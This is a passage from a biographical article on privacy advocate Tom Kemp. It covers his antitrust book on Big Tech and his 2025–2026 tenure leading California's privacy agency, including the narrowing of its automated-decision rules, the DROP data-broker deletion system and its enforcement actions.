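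His clearest example is Google's advertising business. Google supplies tools to the advertisers who buy space and the publishers who sell it, and also runs an exchange where they trade. Kemp compared it to a baseball player who is "the pitcher, the hitter, and the umpire". A federal judge accepted much of this argument in April 2025, ruling that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' tools and for exchanges, though not for advertisers' tools.

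He makes a similar complaint about Amazon, which critics accuse of studying what sells on its marketplace and then selling its own copies. He also makes it about app stores, where Apple and Google charge outside developers up to 30 percent of a sale but pay no such fee on their own products. Breitbarth replied that the fee also pays for security. Kemp answered that reviewing apps costs Apple a couple of hundred million dollars a year, while the fee brings in at least $20 billion. If those figures are roughly right, the fee is very profitable, but that does not establish that phones would be equally safe if Apple had less control.

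Kemp would challenge more acquisitions, especially of AI companies, and is open to breaking up the largest firms. He points out that the breakup of the telephone company AT&T led to a lot of innovation. He also suggests making companies share their AI patents, as a 1956 settlement required of AT&T's Bell System. He credits that settlement with producing the transistor and the solar cell, but Bell's scientists had already invented both, in 1947 and 1954. The settlement did help other companies use Bell's inventions, which is a reasonable argument for sharing patents.

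Kemp's most disturbing example of harm to children comes from TikTok, which complicates this part of the book's argument. TikTok is not one of the five companies, and it won a huge audience in a market that Meta and Google supposedly controlled. If rivals also make money by holding people's attention, more competition could make the problem worse. Kemp's case for breaking up companies does not address this, but his design rules would, because they would apply to companies of every size.

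### What reviewers thought

SiliconANGLE called the book "very useful, effective and interesting", and recommended it to business managers as well as consumers. Readers who received free advance copies mostly praised its clear explanations, but several said in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* that people who follow technology news would find little new. One found it repetitive and wanted a longer appendix on protecting personal privacy, while another wanted examples from poorer countries. These reviews are good evidence that a layman can follow the book, but they provide little evidence about whether its remedies would work.

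The endorsements deserve less weight. One came from the chief executive of Holistic AI, an AI governance company that Kemp later listed among his investments. Such a company could gain customers from the audits and certificates Kemp recommends.

### Costs, conflicts and the states

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects the companies it is meant to restrain. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that state AI laws burden small companies most, while large ones can absorb the expense. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* cites a forecast that Colorado's AI law would lead to the loss of more than 30,000 jobs. Neither is a response to Kemp, but both arguments are relevant to the impact assessments he wanted from "Big Tech and others". The AI Transparency Act largely avoids the problem through its threshold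 of a million monthly users. A similar threshold would suit some of his other proposals, though a small company's hiring software can discriminate as badly as a large one's.

Privacy and competition can also conflict. App Tracking Transparency, which Kemp tells iPhone owners to use, limits the data that Apple's competitors can collect. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for introducing the feature in a way the authority said was unfair to smaller publishers. Breitbarth asked Kemp whether, if a company were broken up, each new company would get all of the old one's data, some of it or none. Kemp explained why Google's advertising business was unfair but didn't answer the question. This is a significant gap in a book about both privacy and monopoly, because copying the data to every successor would multiply the risks described in its opening chapters.

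Kemp conceded to Ahmed that having to follow a different privacy law in every state made compliance very difficult for companies, and he hoped for a national standard. But he wanted it to set a minimum that states could exceed, because Congress might not update its law for 30 or 40 years. In spring 2024, when Congress was considering the American Privacy Rights Act, Kemp (2024) wrote that the bill fell far short of California's rules on data brokers. He also proposed a compromise on how far it should override state laws. The bill never reached a floor vote, consistent with his 2023 prediction to SiliconANGLE that no federal privacy law was coming.

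## Executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025 to 2026

### Appointment and powers

Ashkan Soltani, the first executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, later renamed CalPrivacy), announced on 8 November 2024 that he would leave in January (CPPA, 2024). The board approved a hiring plan the same day. Staff would run parts of the search, but board members would make the final decision, according to CPPA's *Summary table of motions*.

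The board named Kemp executive director on 14 March 2025, and he started on 1 April. The board needs a majority of its five members to choose a director, according to Manatt's *California Privacy Update* (2025). The published table includes no vote on Kemp, probably because state boards can decide appointments in closed session. One of the five members was Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the Proposition 24 campaign, on which Kemp volunteered.

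The agency's handbook for board members describes the executive director's limited powers (CPPA, 2024). Kemp ran the agency from day to day and managed its staff, but the board could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason. Under a standing delegation, he could hire people, hold hearings on whether there was probable cause to pursue a business, and send finished regulations to the state office that reviews them. Only the board could adopt a regulation, resolve an enforcement case or decide which bills the agency would support. The governor appoints two of the board's five members, including the chair, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each.

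Published reaction to Kemp's move from campaigner to regulator was sparse and mild. Yuan and Swift (2025), in *New head of California privacy regulator brings history in business, policy advocacy*, reported that his business background counted in his favour. Consumer groups worried more that the agency was giving way to business. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) linked that worry to the departures of Soltani and of Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the AI rules. By 2026 Kemp was speaking at an advertising industry body's annual summit about making privacy "easy" for both consumers and businesses, according to NAI's *A Fireside Chat with CalPrivacy's Executive Director Tom Kemp* (2026).

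### How the rules on automated decisions shrank

Kemp inherited an unfinished set of rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Proposition 24 had required the agency to write them, and the agency first asked for comments in February 2023. The board voted three to two to advance a draft in March 2024. That November it voted four to one to open formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed.

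The November draft covered software that makes a decision, replaces human judgement or "substantially facilitate[s]" it, a definition that the advertising agencies' association 4As called very broad. It could include a score that a recruiter relied on heavily. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained that an earlier version also applied to "extensive profiling", which meant profiling people at work, in education, in public places or for behavioural advertising (ads targeted by what people have done online). That version also covered the use of personal information to train systems that could identify people or generate deepfakes.

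Business groups said the agency was exceeding its powers. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the agency's draft rules encroached on work the legislature and governor were already doing. On 4 April, Kemp's fourth day in the job, the board narrowed the main definitions and dropped the planned limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported Mactaggart's warning that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the rules as drafted.

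In April nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups urged the agency to keep regulating AI. About a week later Governor Newsom wrote to support the cuts. On 1 May the board voted 5–0 to release the reduced text for comment, and on 24 July it adopted a largely unchanged version, again 5–0.

| | November 2024 draft | Text after the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes, replaces or substantially facilitates a human decision | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
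| Behavioural advertising | Profiling for it requires a risk assessment | No longer a trigger |
| The term "artificial intelligence" | In the definition of ADMT | Gone |
| Estimated cost to business, first year | $834 million | $143 million |
| Estimated cost to business, ten years | $10 billion | $4.8 billion |

Removing the term "artificial intelligence" was the least important change. A commenter feared that companies would now claim their AI was exempt, but the CPPA replied that the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition, including AI.

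The narrower definition matters more. Suppose a lender's software scores loan applications and an employee signs off on each result. The ADMT rules apply if the employee simply approves whatever the software recommends, but not if the employee knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. Supporters of stronger rules told Jefferson Public Radio that companies would escape the rules by calling their software advisory. The test as written is strict enough to prevent that, but CalPrivacy would have to find out what the employee actually does.

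Agency staff predicted that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. In The Record's interview *The head of the California Privacy Protection Agency*, Kemp called that figure "kind of misleading", saying that most businesses use Google or Facebook for behavioural advertising rather than doing it themselves. That may explain why the number fell so far, but the defence is awkward for Kemp, who wrote *Containing Big Tech*, because the change also helped Google and Meta. The two companies are not fully exempt, since a business must still assess the risks of selling personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. The gap in the rules is widest where a company targets ads using data it gathered on its own services.

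Staff under Kemp's leadership proposed the May changes, and he defended them in public, though he did not start this retreat and had no vote on it. He told The Record that the word AI does not appear in the law voters passed in 2020, and that the agency had listened to people who thought it was going beyond its mandate. Since industry still wanted less regulation and privacy groups wanted more, he thought the agency might have found a "happy medium". He said California still had the most robust rules in the country, "and I don't apologize for that."

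The claim about other states is stronger than the one about the happy medium. Complaints from both sides don't show that a rule strikes the right balance, and every major change in 2025 had favored industry. Kemp was firmer about the agency's authority, telling Duball that Proposition 24 requires regulations on these subjects and contains "no carve out". He also said that the agency could add to them later.

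### What businesses must do

The ADMT rules apply to significant decisions, which PYMNTS lists as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business that leaves such a decision to software must let people find out how it used the software on them. It must also let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human.

The risk assessment rules apply to more activities. A business must complete an assessment if it sells or shares personal information, processes sensitive information, uses ADMT for a significant decision or trains ADMT for certain purposes. It must also complete one before using software to infer things about students, job applicants or workers. In the assessment, the business describes the information it will process and weighs the risk to the people concerned.

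For cybersecurity audits, an independent auditor examines each year how a business protects personal information, and the business certifies to CalPrivacy that the audit took place. Kemp told The Record that this requirement "applies to all businesses", but that is too broad. According to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*, only "certain businesses" have to carry out the audits and assessments. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the deadlines:

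| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Rules take effect and risk assessments begin |
| 1 January 2027 | Businesses using ADMT for significant decisions must comply |
| 1 April 2028 | Businesses confirm their risk assessments and submit summaries; those with revenue above $100 million certify their first audits |
| 1 April 2029 | Businesses with revenue of $50 million to $100 million certify audits |
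| 1 April 2030 | Smaller businesses certify audits |

Privacy groups objected most to the rules on risk assessments. Board member Brandie Nonnecke had worried in May that companies might end up "writing the exam by which they're graded". IAPP reported that John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, said the agency had "hollowed out" the assessments. The critics have a good case, because a business sends CalPrivacy a summary and a statement that it did the work, whereas Kemp's book had called for companies to give regulators the assessments themselves.

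TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that even the reduced rules were too broad and that the agency had exaggerated their benefits. The agency estimated benefits of $282 billion over ten years, nearly 60 times the $4.8 billion cost, mostly from a fall in crime. That ratio deserves little trust because it is hard to forecast how many crimes an audit will prevent, but the benefits could be a small fraction of the estimate and still exceed the cost.

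### How DROP works, and what it has done

On the DROP website, a resident confirms that they live in California and enters details such as their name, date of birth, e-mail address and telephone number. The system hashes these details, which turns them into scrambled codes, and adds the codes to lists for data brokers. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. The same e-mail address always produces the same code, so a broker can recognise people already in its files without easily learning anyone else's address. When it finds a match, it deletes what it holds on that person, apart from exempt data, and reports the result. The resident can check the outcome on the website.

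Brokers help pay for this through an annual registration fee, which the board set at $6,000 in September 2025. The fee would bring in more than $3 million a year from the roughly 500 registered brokers.

DROP opened to the public on 1 January 2026. Bracy (2026) reported more than 215,000 sign-ups early in the year. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, when penalties also began. In November, according to Smalley, Kemp said that more than 600,000 people were using DROP and that each had forced over 200 deletions on average. Those figures imply more than 120 million deletions in total.

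Both numbers come from Kemp, and the second presumably depends on what brokers report. Independent audits of brokers do not begin until 2028. If each deletion came from a different broker, the average user was in the files of about two in five registered brokers. The true share may be lower, because brokers had time for two or three rounds of deletions between August and late November and may have deleted new data about the same people more than once. Kemp's 2023 estimate of half an hour per request suggests that requesting 200 deletions individually would have taken one person about 100 hours. Users make up roughly 1.5 percent of Californians, so most residents' data is still on sale.

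After a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband were killed in June 2025, it emerged that the suspect had a list of data brokers in his car. The Record asked Kemp whether the suspect could have found their address at a courthouse instead. Kemp answered that a courthouse visit takes effort and leaves a record, while a broker sells the address together with the phone numbers and addresses of relatives. That is a good reason to regulate brokers, but DROP solves only part of the problem because public records are exempt from deletion.

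Kemp expected the Delete Act's fines to change data brokers' behaviour, because a broker that ignored deletion requests from a million people could owe $200 million. He warned in 2025 that failing to register would not get a broker "off the hook".

### Enforcement

CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* explains that the agency's enforcement staff investigate businesses and bring cases, and that the board decides the outcome. Kemp could influence the agency's approach to enforcement but could not impose a fine. He told Duball that consumer complaints had prompted many of the open investigations and that staff tried to "walk a mile in the consumer's shoes". They would click a website's "Do not sell or share my information" link to see what happened, or check whether the site obeyed an opt-out preference signal.

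On 3 March 2026 the agency announced a $1.1 million fine against PlayOn Sports, which streams and sells tickets to school sports events, for violations involving students. The agency had also hired its first chief auditor, Sabrina Boyson Ross, and opened an audits division, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come* (2026). Auditors can examine a company before anyone complains, which matters because people rarely see what a business does with their data.

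The largest fine came in November 2026, when FedEx had to change its practices and pay close to $3 million for violating the CCPA. FedEx has annual revenue above $80 billion, so the fine equals about 20 minutes of revenue. The required changes, legal costs and embarrassment probably matter more. When The Record asked whether California should aim for something like Texas's $1.375 billion privacy settlement with Google, Kemp replied that the agency was "not chasing after fines for the sake of the size".

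Kemp wanted insiders to come forward because an employee can describe the scale of a violation that investigators might take months to prove. In 2026, the agency sponsored a bill to encourage such whistleblowers.

### Browser signals and a wider right to delete

The agency also sponsored the Opt Me Out Act, AB 566, which Newsom signed in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, web browser makers must include a setting that sends an opt-out preference signal (National Law Review, *CALPRIVACY WRAPPED*, 2025). California businesses already had to obey such signals, but most people used browsers that could not send one without extra software.

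Kemp had recommended such a signal in his book, but the agency's plan predates him. The board backed a browser requirement in December 2023 and again a year later, after Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, AB 3048. Kemp contributed by arguing for the second attempt. He told the board in May 2025 that a large advertising platform had begun to let its partners use fingerprinting (Privacy Daily, 2025). Fingerprinting identifies a device by its particular combination of hardware and software, so blocking cookies does not stop it. An opt-out signal does not block it either, but it makes selling or sharing the resulting data illegal.

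Kemp wanted the signal on "all platforms", but the act covers only browsers, so it does much less for people who mostly use phone apps. In November 2026 the board considered detailed rules on the signals, and CalPrivacy (2026) opened the rules for public comment on 4 December.

A second sponsored law followed in September 2026. Senator Josh Becker, Kemp's old ally on the Delete Act, wrote it, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Appel's *New California law expands personal data deletion mandate for businesses* (2026) explains that the law closes the gap in the CCPA's right to delete by applying deletion requests to personal data no matter who first collected it. A shop, for example, will also have to delete data about a customer that it bought from a data broker. The law complements DROP, which covers data brokers but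 not the many businesses that have already bought data from them.

### The dispute over federal preemption

A federal law could preempt, or override, much of this work. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Members of Congress were also drafting a national privacy law. A ban on state AI regulation could remove CalPrivacy's ADMT rules, and a national privacy law could replace the CCPA itself.

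The agency lobbied against preemption. Kemp told The Record that technology changes too quickly to "put in amber a law" and that states need room to experiment. He expected both parties to accept this view, as they had over the AI moratorium, but conceded that preemption was "definitely possible".

The White House regards some state laws as "burdensome" to AI development. A national company must either follow different rules in each state or apply the strictest ones everywhere, which gives California influence over people who cannot vote there. Kemp had long acknowledged this difficulty, and the agency tried to reduce it. Its 2025 draft showed by example how a business that complied with Colorado's law could also satisfy California's rules on risk assessments.

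Kemp's point about speed is weaker than it sounds, because California will have taken almost four years to go from first requesting comments on automated decision-making technology to requiring businesses to comply. But Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so preemption could leave Californians with weaker protection and little prospect of improving it.

### Departure

Kemp announced on 24 November 2026 that he would leave in December, after about 20 months as director. In his statement he called the agency's work "a case study of how to deliver innovative government services". He gave no reason for leaving and did not identify the job he starts in January. By early December neither his exact last day nor a successor was public.

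The new employer's identity matters because Kemp knows how the agency chooses and builds its cases. Proposition 24 bars board members from working, for a year after they leave office, for any business the agency acted against during their tenure. The ban does not mention the executive director, although California's general rules restrict lobbying by former senior officials of their old agencies for a year.

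When Soltani left, the board made chief deputy director Tiffany Garcia interim director until Kemp arrived. She was still chief deputy in November 2026, according to CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). If the executive director post is vacant, board chair Jennifer Urban can act for the agency between meetings, but she cannot resolve enforcement cases or make rules on her own.
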